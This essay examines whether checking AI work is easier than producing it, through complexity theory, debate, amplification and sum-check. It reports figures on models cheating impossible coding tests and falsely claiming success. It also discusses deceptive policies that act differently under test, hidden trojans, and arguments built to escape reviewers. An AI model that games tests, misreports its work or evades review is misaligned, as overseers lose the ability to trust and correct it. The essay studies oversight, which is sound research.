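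A buyer can insist on work that comes with evidence that it is correct. One commenter on Wentworth's objection compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. If the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, checking it would take precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts can refuse one that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction.

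Wentworth answered that this works for borderline cases but not against an adversary, who will look for work that fools the buyer. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 plans, of which 100 are sound. A strict reviewer accepts only 20 of the sound plans, because the rest are too hard to follow, and also accepts 18 of the 900 unsound ones. Rejecting 80 sound plans only wastes time, since the AI system can always write more. But 18 of the 38 accepted plans are unsound, so a buyer who keeps asking until the reviewer accepts something gets an unsound plan almost half the time.

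Leike drew the same distinction in a forum discussion. He wrote that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than recognizing good ones, because extra computing power can compensate for good proposals that reviewers miss. He thought unaided people would probably accept some bad alignment proposals, but hoped that people assisted by AI could avoid doing so.

How many unsound plans pass review depends on where the plans come from. One participant in that discussion supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those would be correct. A system that picked a promising one at random would then almost never pick a correct one. The reply was that, by the same reasoning, almost all human research would be persuasive nonsense, and most of it isn't. Human researchers don't pick at random, and a critic added that they can also examine the thinking behind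 their own proposals. Whether an AI system's proposals resemble theirs depends on how its developers trained it, so counting possible proposals can't settle the question.

Another commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* replied that Wentworth argues against "verification is easy", when the claim in dispute is "verification is easier than generation". On this view, hidden faults in a fridge or a keyboard are weak evidence against the second claim unless making a better one would be easier than noticing the faults.

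The commenter is right about the logic, but a plan to delegate may need the stronger claim. If a safety analysis takes 10,000 hours to write and 500 to check, checking is twenty times faster, but a regulator with 100 hours still can't do it. Wentworth replied to a similar criticism that he doesn't need most properties to be hard to verify, because one is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it. His opponents can answer that delegation usually works when there is a reasonable chance of catching each fault, as it does with fraud. Much of this disagreement is about whether people could recover from a fault they missed.

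### Certificates for flaws and for their absence

Part of the argument about checking concerns which claim the checker has to confirm. Take a plant with three valves, x, y and z. Write x for "valve x is open" and "not x" for "valve x is shut". The plant is safe in any state where at least one of its safeguards works, and the designers have installed three:

(x and y) or (not x and z) or (not y and not z)

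A critic can prove that the design has a flaw by naming one state, with x open, y shut and z open. Anyone can substitute these values and see that all three brackets fail. This state is called a certificate, or witness, and finding it may have taken a long search.

Now suppose the designers add two more safeguards:

(x and y) or (not x and z) or (not y and not z) or (x and z) or (y and not z)

The claim that the design has no flaw is a claim about every state. Trying all eight states would confirm it, but with 100 valves that would be as hopeless as trying every assignment of a long formula. This design also has a short proof of safety. If z is open, either the second or the fourth bracket holds, whatever x is, and if z is shut, either the third or the fifth holds, whatever y is. A flaw always has a short certificate, but most theorists believe that NP differs from co-NP, which would mean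 that whatever rules of proof people adopt, some flawless designs have no short proof under those rules.

Code review has the same structure. A reviewer can demonstrate a security hole by supplying an input that breaks the program, but showing that there is no hole requires ruling out every input. The commenter who used the sand pile argued that this makes AI assistance valuable, because people can delegate the search for holes and then check each report. They had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once pointed out. Wentworth replied that people mostly wouldn't notice the cases where they fail, so a shortage of known cases is little evidence that they are rare. The commenter answered that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, 10 hours or 100 hours to confirm, and can settle disputes about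 software by carrying out the attack.

This is a good method when the program is safe to run, but Leike concedes that it may not be. If reviewers fear that AI-written code contains a trojan, they can't run it to see what happens. He suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

It is also hard to know when to stop checking. Another commenter noted that an AI critic can report a flaw, wait for the fix and report the next one without ever showing that the code is safe. When the critic reports nothing, how much people learn depends on how good it is. Suppose the code had a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the critic finds such flaws 90% of the time. After it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw is about 9%. If a second critic, whose misses are independent of the first's, also reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. A second copy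 of the same model, with the same blind spots, would leave it at 9%. The estimate also assumes that people can confirm a correct report. That assumption fails for an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither the judge nor an honest critic can feasibly find.

### Placing "is aligned AI possible?" in the hierarchy

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes, all inside PSPACE, in which each level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". NP and co-NP are on the first level. On the second level, Σ₂P contains questions of the form "is there a design that works in every situation?", and Π₂P contains questions of the opposite form, "does every design fail in some situation?"

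In 2019, commenters on Christiano's post *Aligning a toy model of optimization* tried to place alignment on this ladder. The toy model is a magic box called Opt. Given a program U that assigns a score to every string of n bits, Opt returns the string with the highest score, using only n times as much compute as one run of U. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ runs. Someone could build a powerful unaligned AI system by using Opt twice, first to find a program that predicts the system's sensor data, including its reward, and then to find a policy that earns a high reward when it interacts with that program. Christiano asked whether anyone could use Opt to build an aligned system that is equally capable.

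Wei Dai, an engineer known for work in cryptography, proposed classes for several related questions, and later compared them with questions about ciphers:

| Question about alignment | Class Wei Dai suggests | The same pattern for ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Does this AI design have a flaw, or is it aligned? | NP or co-NP | Individual researchers find flaws; people trust a cipher after many have tried and failed to break it |
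| Can anyone design an aligned AI? | Σ₂P | Government-sponsored contests that the whole field joins |
| Is aligned AI impossible? | Π₂P | Nobody knows how to show that every cipher above a certain speed is insecure |
| Is there an aligned AI that comes with a clear argument that it is aligned? | NP | |
| Is there a clear argument that aligned AI is impossible? | NP | |

The last two questions are in NP because they ask for an argument that a person can check. Wei Dai worried that aligned AI might be impossible and that there might be no short argument showing this. Christiano replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often a short argument showing it, though he called this far from certain. He also doubted that being in NP makes a question easier in practice, since both NP and Σ₂P contain problems that nobody can solve.

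The table doesn't work if taken literally, because "Is aligned AI possible?" is a single question and so has no complexity class. The table also assumes that someone shown a supposed flaw can quickly confirm it, which requires a definition of misbehaviour. Wei Dai presented the classes as human analogues of the formal ones, and read that way they describe what kind of evidence would convince people.

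A commenter named Buck concluded that, given one fixed policy, people can use Opt to search for an input on which the policy behaves badly, with U returning 1 for bad behaviour and 0 otherwise. If Opt finds such an input, they don't run the policy. At worst, such a system does nothing, which is better than doing harm. But they can't use Opt to search for a policy that is good on every input, because U would then have to call Opt, which the toy model rules out. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted that anyone could write the program that recognises bad behaviour, particularly if the policy is deceptive and behaves differently when a test could catch it. Christiano answered that he hoped to get most of that program from Opt as well.

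### What made the Riemann proof checkable

Some claims about every case do have usable proofs that computers can check. One is the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, which states that all of the infinitely many "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a particular line. A single zero elsewhere would refute it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

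A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib.
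4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including Lean's own and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks, which he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems use.

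Nobody had to understand the proof to certify it. Rubinstein's working guide for human readers, 265 pages long in its second version, still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Finding the proof took months of work with Claude, while certifying it took about a day. This is an extreme case of the asymmetry that Leike and Christiano describe. It holds because people had to judge only the first item on the list, a short statement that experts had already examined, and machines could do the rest.

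Software can reach the same standard when someone has written down what it should do. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq.

An alignment plan fails the first check because no library contains a vetted formal statement of "this AI system will not deceive its developers". A Lean proof would only prove whatever statement its author had written instead, so passing the other three checks would not show that the system is safe. Researchers can still use machine-checked proofs for parts of a plan, such as a claim that a monitor sees every message an AI system sends, once they have defined the monitor and the channels.

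### How well people check AI work

Without a formal statement, the argument for delegation depends on how well people and models review AI research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. They note that some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but expect alignment research to include many on which people make systematic errors.

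Their main example is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal. Developers can't safely test this by giving the system a chance to cause a disaster, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge how much those substitutes show about the system itself and how far several pieces of evidence share the same weakness, and mistakes in these judgments can make the assessment badly wrong even if every experiment is right.

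Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find AI errors harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures showing that models produce bad work, at least on tasks chosen to be difficult. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These misbehaviour rates don't measure how often a reviewer would have been fooled. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so their argument depends on what happens as tasks get harder.

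Leike's more recent evidence is mixed. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. He also argues that much of this research is measurable. Anthropic measures how well aligned a model is by having one AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving in invented scenarios and another judge the transcripts. On this measure, the Claude models of late 2025 did much better than those released in May. He calls the method very imperfect, and the scores do not measure how often the judge is wrong. A commenter objected that errors of judgement occur throughout a model's research, and that closely related models would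 miss the same ones.

Other Anthropic researchers avoided the difficulty in a 2026 study of automated alignment research. They chose problems with public benchmarks, such as tests for deception, and cited the warning from Bowkis and colleagues about tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. Choosing problems with benchmarks makes the results easier to trust, but it leaves out the tasks that are hardest to check.

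In 2022, Leike described a more direct measurement, in which researchers deliberately make some of a model's answers worse, then count how often reviewers notice with and without AI assistance. In an OpenAI experiment from that period, people assisted by a model found 50% more flaws than they found alone, on a task that was not hard for humans. Researchers who plant errors know the right answer, which reviewers of AI research usually don't. But planted errors don't reflect the effects of training that rewards a model for errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, and developers then train the model against the kinds reviewers catch, most of the remaining errors will be the kinds reviewers miss.

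## Working out which problems an oversight method can reach in theory

Reviewers who cannot assess an AI system's work alone may be able to if a second AI system points out the flaws. Theorists can work out exactly which problems a reviewer could judge with this help if they model the reviewer as something simpler. Irving and colleagues model the judge of a debate as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and makes no mistakes, and they let the two debaters compute without limit. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

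### A debate about three variables

A quantified formula is a true/false formula of the kind used in satisfiability, with "there exists" or "for all" attached to each variable in turn:

there exists x, for all y, there exists z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

Alice argues that a quantified formula is true, and Bob argues that it is false. They go through the variables from left to right, with Alice picking the value of each "there exists" variable and Bob picking the value of each "for all" variable. The judge then substitutes these values into the formula. Alice wins if every clause holds, and Bob wins otherwise.

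The last two clauses are both true only if y and z have opposite values, so Alice's best final move is always the opposite of Bob's.

| Alice's x | Bob's y | Alice's best z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | Alice |
| true | false | true | Alice |
| false | true | false | Alice |
| false | false | either | Bob, because "x or y" fails |

If Alice opens with x true, she wins whatever Bob does, which is what it means for the formula to be true. If she opens with x false, Bob can win, and the judge will then wrongly conclude that the formula is false. So the verdict is reliable only if both sides play well. The order of moves also matters, because if Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could copy her value and break one of the last two clauses.

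The judge examines a single line of play. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible lines, and the judge still examines only one.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Deciding whether quantified Boolean formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so a debate that can settle them can settle any problem in PSPACE once it is translated into such a formula. A direct proof shows more clearly how a debate compresses a very long calculation.

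Counting primes is a good first case. Suppose Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob disputes the first half. Alice then claims three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the count from 6 to 10. She claims one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10, and Bob disputes the count from 9 to 10. Alice now has to name a prime, so she says 9, and the judge divides it by 3. The judge has done a few additions and one primality test. If the range runs up to 2^n, the debate takes about n rounds, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

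The general proof replaces the range of numbers with a stretch of time. It applies to any machine that uses at most s bits of memory, where s is polynomial in the input size and includes the machine's internal state. The memory can be in at most 2ˢ states. A machine that returns to an earlier state will loop forever, so one that stops must stop within 2ˢ steps. Suppose Alice claims that the machine answers "yes".

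1. Alice writes down the final state of the memory, which must be one in which the machine has answered "yes".
2. She writes down the state halfway through the calculation.
3. Bob says which half he disputes.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on the disputed half. After s rounds, only one step of the calculation is in dispute.
5. The judge applies the machine's rules to that one step and sees whether it is correct.

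If Alice's claim is true, she can write down the real halfway state each time, and both halves will be correct. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever state she invents, and Bob can dispute that half. The error therefore remains when the dispute is small enough for the judge to check. With 1,000 bits of memory, the calculation could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, but the debate takes 1,000 rounds, in which Alice writes about a million bits.

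Debate can't reach problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win by searching the possible debates with backtracking. A position is a win for Alice if at least one continuation is a win for her on her turn, or if every continuation is on Bob's turn. The search can take exponential time, but the computer has to store only the current debate and its place in the search. Irving and colleagues prove the converse, that debate can reach every problem in PSPACE, by citing a textbook. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the full result to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976.

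The halving procedure works only if the judge knows the machine's rules, so the theorem applies only to questions that pass the unlimited-computation test.

The procedure also needs a deterministic program. If each step of a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. For example, she could forecast a company's bankruptcy through 500 small pieces of bad luck, none surprising on its own. Irving and colleagues note that fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but they doubt that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the process is chaotic. They leave open how to design a natural protocol for such questions.

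### How much the judge has to read

In the halving debate, the judge can ignore almost everything that Alice and Bob wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how few bits a judge needs to read. They add a final stage in which Alice writes out the judge's own calculation, one logic gate at a time, and Bob points to a gate that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value at that gate and the values of its two inputs. If the calculation has m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this method covers every problem that debate can decide, and that the number of bits grows only as the logarithm of the input size.

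An older result further reduces how much of the debate the judge needs. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes debates in which the judge tosses coins and the players encode their moves in a special way. The judge then needs only a constant number of bits from the debate, however long it is. This number excludes the bits of the question itself, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count.

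These are counts of bits, but a person may need to understand a lot to judge even one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a mathematical debate might come down to whether a "free functor" is unique, given three facts about functors and adjoints that both sides accept. They argue that someone who knows none of the terms could still check the logic, though they expect it to leave readers uneasy.

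### How the number of rounds matters

If only Alice speaks, debate reduces to NP, because her one argument x about the question q is a witness that the judge checks in polynomial time by running H(q, x). Each further turn adds a quantifier.

| Turns | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) accepts | P |
| 1 | there exists x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| 2 | there exists x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
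| n, fixed | n alternating quantifiers, then H accepts | Σₙ P, on the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Growing polynomially with q | as many alternating quantifiers as there are turns, then H accepts | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues illustrate a two-turn debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, Bob replies with Bali, and a judge who can compare any two places picks the better one. Alice is sure not to lose only if she names a place that no other place beats. In practice, the judge may need more turns to compare the two places. For example, Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that an expedited service takes two weeks.

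The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. A debate with six turns stays on the sixth level of the hierarchy, no matter how capable the debaters are. Most theorists believe that each level is larger than the one before and that PSPACE is larger than all of them, though nobody has proved either. A designer who appeals to the PSPACE result has to let debates grow longer as questions grow larger. In the halving proof, doubling the machine's memory doubles the number of rounds.

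### The MNIST experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues tested their debate method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, because AI systems could not yet debate usefully in ordinary language when they proposed it. Two players saw the whole image, and a judge saw none of it. Each player first named a digit, one honestly and the other falsely. They then took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, and the judge picked the named digit that better fitted the revealed pixels. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them.

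Irving and colleagues first trained a small neural network to recognise digits from a few random pixels, then used it as the judge. They didn't train the two players, which instead used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge as it searched. This brought the players fairly close to perfect play. For each image, the researchers ran games with all nine possible lies and counted the image as a success only if the honest player beat every lie.

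| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Committing to a digit at the start made a large difference, because the liar could no longer switch to whichever digit the revealed pixels suggested. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels, since an honest player could otherwise have refuted an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

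The experiment tests one part of the theorem, that competition between strong players lets a fixed, weak judge reach answers it could not reach alone. It provides no evidence about PSPACE, because the images were all the same size and the games all had four or six moves. The judge also lacked information rather than computing power, since a network of the same kind that saw the whole image would have had little trouble naming the digit. Irving and colleagues chose to limit information instead because in 2018 they had few systems that could out-think a human judge, but could easily show the players something the judge could not see.

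### HCH and Hubinger's catalogue

Debate is one of several methods that theorists have analysed in this way. Another is iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for an AI system, and developers train the system to imitate the person's answers. The idealised result of this training is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* credits the idea to Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person called Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. To count the primes up to a million, Hugh can ask one copy about the first half of the range and another about the second half, then add their answers. The copies can split their ranges in the same way, so none has to do more than one addition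 or one primality test.

In July 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger drew up a catalogue of such methods, arranged by complexity class. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, starts from three premises:

1. The person works in polynomial time, and can reliably solve every problem in P but nothing beyond it.
2. The training procedure and the models it produces can be arbitrarily powerful.
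3. During training, the person can query the models as an oracle.

An oversight method "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly on every input. A model is optimal if it does as well as possible on the training objective, given the person's strategy. The person only needs to know that the model is optimal and doesn't need to be able to check its answers.

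| Class | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning | The model copies the person's unaided answers |
| PSPACE | Debate | Two models argue before the person |
| EXP | Amplification | The model copies the answers the person gives with its help, as in HCH |
| EXP | Recursive reward modelling | The person scores a model's work with help from AI systems |
| EXP | Market making | One model predicts what the person will conclude, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction |
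| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination | A debater can question earlier copies of the opponent |
| All decidable problems | Amplification or market making with pointers | Messages can refer to texts of any length, and the person opens only the parts needed |

These are lower bounds, so a method may reach harder problems than the table shows. Hubinger's first version put amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE. A commenter then sketched a proof that they reach EXP. Hubinger had been preparing a similar proof and published a corrected list within a week.

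The commenter's proof shows what HCH can do that debate can't. Take a machine that runs for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps and leaves its answer in the first cell of its memory. Nobody could write down its whole memory, but a question about one cell at one step is short, since 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. To work out what is in cell 57 at step t, Hugh asks the model about cells 56, 57 and 58 at step t − 1, including whether the machine was reading one of them and what it was about to do, and then applies the machine's rules. At step 0 he can read the answer off the input. If the model is right about every cell at step t − 1, then Hugh is right about every cell at step t, and so is a model that imitates him perfectly. By induction, the model is right about the first cell at the last step, which holds the machine's answer.

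Here the chain of copies is 2¹⁰⁰ consultations long. Irving and colleagues matched amplification with PSPACE by assuming a chain of polynomial length, so the larger class comes from removing that limit. The proof also requires the model to be right about roughly 10⁶⁰ different questions, because an early mistake can spread to every answer that depends on it.

Hubinger derives the result for recursive reward modelling from the one for amplification. The person scores each answer by how close it is to the one they would have given with the model's help. A model can get the highest score only by imitating the person, so the same proof applies.

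### Why cross-examination reaches NEXP

Cross-examination was developed in response to problems that arose in actual debates. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles before a judge who didn't know the subject. In one puzzle, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, a dishonest debater argued that the water spills over because the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, so whichever part of the argument the opponent attacked, the debater could choose the meaning that made that part true.

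The halving debate has the same weakness when the machine's memory is too large to write down. Alice can only describe the halfway state vaguely, so she can wait until Bob chooses which half to dispute and then fill in details that fit that half.

Under cross-examination, Bob can question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about what Bob attacked later, so it can't adjust its answer to that attack. Developers can easily do this with an AI model by restoring it to an earlier state. For human debaters, the researchers had to invent substitutes for the copy, such as a partner who waited outside the room.

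To see how this reaches NEXP, consider the problem of deciding whether a formula with 2ⁿ variables, three per clause, is satisfiable, given only a small circuit that produces any clause on request. Alice claims that the formula is satisfiable, but the satisfying assignment is too long for her to write out. Bob picks a clause and asks three fresh copies of Alice for the value of one variable each. The judge uses the circuit to look up the clause and checks whether the three answers satisfy it.

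If the formula is satisfiable, the copies can all answer from the same satisfying assignment, and every clause will pass. If it isn't, any fixed values the copies would give must fail at least one clause, and Bob can choose that clause. Copies that answer at random will eventually contradict each other, and Bob can show the judge the contradiction. Alice therefore has to commit to a single assignment, even though nobody will ever see all of it.

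The result has a precedent in game theory. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games judged by a polynomial-time referee in which a player can't remember earlier moves. When the player arguing for "yes" is forgetful and the opponent remembers everything, these games can decide exactly the problems in NEXP.

Barnes and colleagues also found reasons to doubt that optimal play would be stable. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, but has to give the same answers as its own copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates can't coordinate secretly and lose if they make different moves. They suspect the game has no equilibrium, in which case a theorem about equilibrium play couldn't be used to predict the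 result of training.

### What the theorems leave out

The first commenter on Hubinger's post argued that nobody can build the optimal models in these schemes, because they would have to solve problems outside P and no physical machine can do that. The arguments for the schemes' safety concern optimal models, so the commenter concluded that they don't establish that any model people actually train would be safe. This objection assumes that P differs from PSPACE when applied to debate, but it needs no such assumption for amplification, because P is known to differ from EXP.

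Another commenter replied that the premises can't all be literally true. If people can solve everything in P, and no machine can solve anything outside it, then no machine can outperform people and there is nothing to oversee. The commenter thought the first premise was plainly false, because a person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Yet the same person can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, and satisfiability is NP-complete. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention.

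In a third example from the comments, people ask a general AI system to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine, and it invents a fast new method for solving the equations. The problem was already in P, but people hadn't written the program. If most of the advantage of advanced AI comes from finding methods like this, then a judge may need help with problems well inside P, and a proof that debate extends the judge's reach from P to PSPACE doesn't address that need.

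Hubinger answered that the proofs are "something like analogies" that indicate how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that results about optimal models don't automatically carry over to real ones, but saw this as a reason to look for guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. The commenter who had attacked the first premise also defended the exercise, comparing it to proving that a learning algorithm would converge under ideal conditions before adapting it to real ones. That comparison seems fair, as long as someone then studies the real conditions.

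Small departures from optimal play can make the honest debater likely to lose. Suppose that in each round of a 1,000-round halving debate, exactly one of the two halves is false, and Bob picks the wrong one 1% of the time. Once he does, Alice is defending a true statement and will win. Bob's chance of following the error to the end is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even with a 0.1% error rate, he succeeds only 37% of the time. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would at least try to be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". Perfect play can also require exponential computation from the honest debater. The original framework assumed the debater could do this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to remove that assumption.

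### Choosing a method by its class

It can count against an oversight method if the problems it can solve all fall in a small complexity class. For example, a model that perfectly imitates the unaided answers of a polynomial-time person can solve only problems in P, and better training won't change that. Ruling out a method this way requires proving an upper bound on the problems it can solve. Most of Hubinger's results are lower bounds, which can show that a method is promising but not that its rivals are limited.

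Reaching a large complexity class is a weak reason to choose an oversight method, because many tasks don't need it. Security holes, for example, have short certificates, so one AI critic is enough to find them, and moving from NP to NEXP adds nothing. Reaching the larger classes also requires stronger assumptions, such as a chain of exponentially many consultations or copies of the AI that can't coordinate. With pointers, the person has to trust conclusions about texts that are too long to read.

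Comparing how many steps two methods need for the same task is often more useful than comparing their complexity classes. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, a debate needs two turns, provided the judge can compare any pair. One debater names a destination, and the other names a better one if it exists. Amplification, in which people break the question into comparisons, needs about ten levels, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. Debate needs fewer steps here even though its complexity class is smaller.

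None of the complexity classes measures how good a human judge has to be. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that, once a judge's ability passes some threshold, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can achieve. The theorem doesn't specify that threshold, and experiments have to determine whether people are above it.

Two methods can also reach the same class for different reasons. Debate and a single prover with a coin-tossing judge both reach PSPACE, but the proof for the single prover fails if the judge has to consult an oracle. Comparing the classes alone therefore misses a possible reason to have a second debater, since theorists now usually model human judgement as an oracle, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) does.

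## Checking whether a proof system still works with a human judge

Debate's guarantee holds only if one of the two AI systems argues for the right answer. An interactive proof with a single prover doesn't need that assumption, and by the theorem IP = PSPACE it can also decide every problem in PSPACE. But the theorem's proof requires the verifier to turn a formula into a polynomial and evaluate it at random points, which nobody can do with a person's judgement.

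### Sum-check with small numbers

The proof turns a formula into a polynomial, a step called arithmetisation. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. So the formula

(x or y) and (not y or z)

becomes

p(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz)

which equals 1 for assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for the rest. Adding up p over all eight assignments therefore counts the ones that satisfy it. The count is four, and the prover wants to convince the verifier of this without making it try all eight.

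The polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the proof depends on them. The two parties work in a finite field, which in this example is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 101. In the first round, the prover sums p over the four choices of y and z, leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, 2x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 3, and checks that they sum to 4. It then picks a random x, say 37. Since 2·37 + 1 = 75, the prover must then show that p(37, y, z), summed over y and z, equals 75. Later rounds remove y and z in the same way.

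| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random choice | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | x = 37 | 75 |
| 2 | 36y² − 8y + 74 | 74 + 1 = 75 | y = 10 | 59 |
| 3 | 2z + 79 | 79 + 81 = 160, which leaves 59 | z = 5 | 89 |

No variables remain, so the verifier calculates p(37, 10, 5) itself. The first bracket comes to 81 and the second to 41, and their product leaves a remainder of 89, as the prover claimed.

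If the prover had claimed five satisfying assignments, it would have had to send a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to five, such as 3x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always leaves the prover with another false claim. At x = 37, its line gives 11, while the true sum is 75. Over the three rounds, a lying prover goes undetected with probability at most 4 in 101, and a prime near a trillion would cut this to about 4 in a trillion. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains that the method reduces a sum over every possible input to one evaluation at a random point. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds.

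Sum-check handles counting. A proof system for PSPACE also has to handle "for all" and "there exists". It replaces "for all y" with the product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there exists y" with the formula for "or" applied to those two values. Each replacement can double the polynomial's degree, so the proof adds rounds that replace powers such as x² with x. This keeps the prover's messages short without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1.

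### A question located at a field element

Now suppose the formula describes a contract, where y means "the supplier's liability has a cap" and z means "the supplier carries insurance". Instead of applying the written rule "not y or z", a lawyer judges whether a contract with these features is acceptable. The lawyer accepts every combination except a cap without insurance, so the four answers are the same as before.

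The prover and verifier can complete all three rounds as before, but the verifier then needs the lawyer's answer at y = 10 and z = 5. No contract corresponds to those values, because 10 is an element of the field, not a number of liability caps, and the lawyer has views only about contracts with or without a cap. Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* identifies this as the only step at which the verifier uses its own description of the formula, while the prover does the hard computation in the rest of the conversation.

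In this tiny case, the verifier could ask the lawyer about all four combinations and work out the polynomial 1 − y + yz from the answers. If the question had 100 yes-or-no features, the polynomial would depend on 2¹⁰⁰ answers, too many to collect. The verifier can't ask the prover for the value either, because it is trying to check whether the prover is honest. A lawyer who made up a number for each strange question would almost certainly give numbers that don't fit any single low-degree polynomial.

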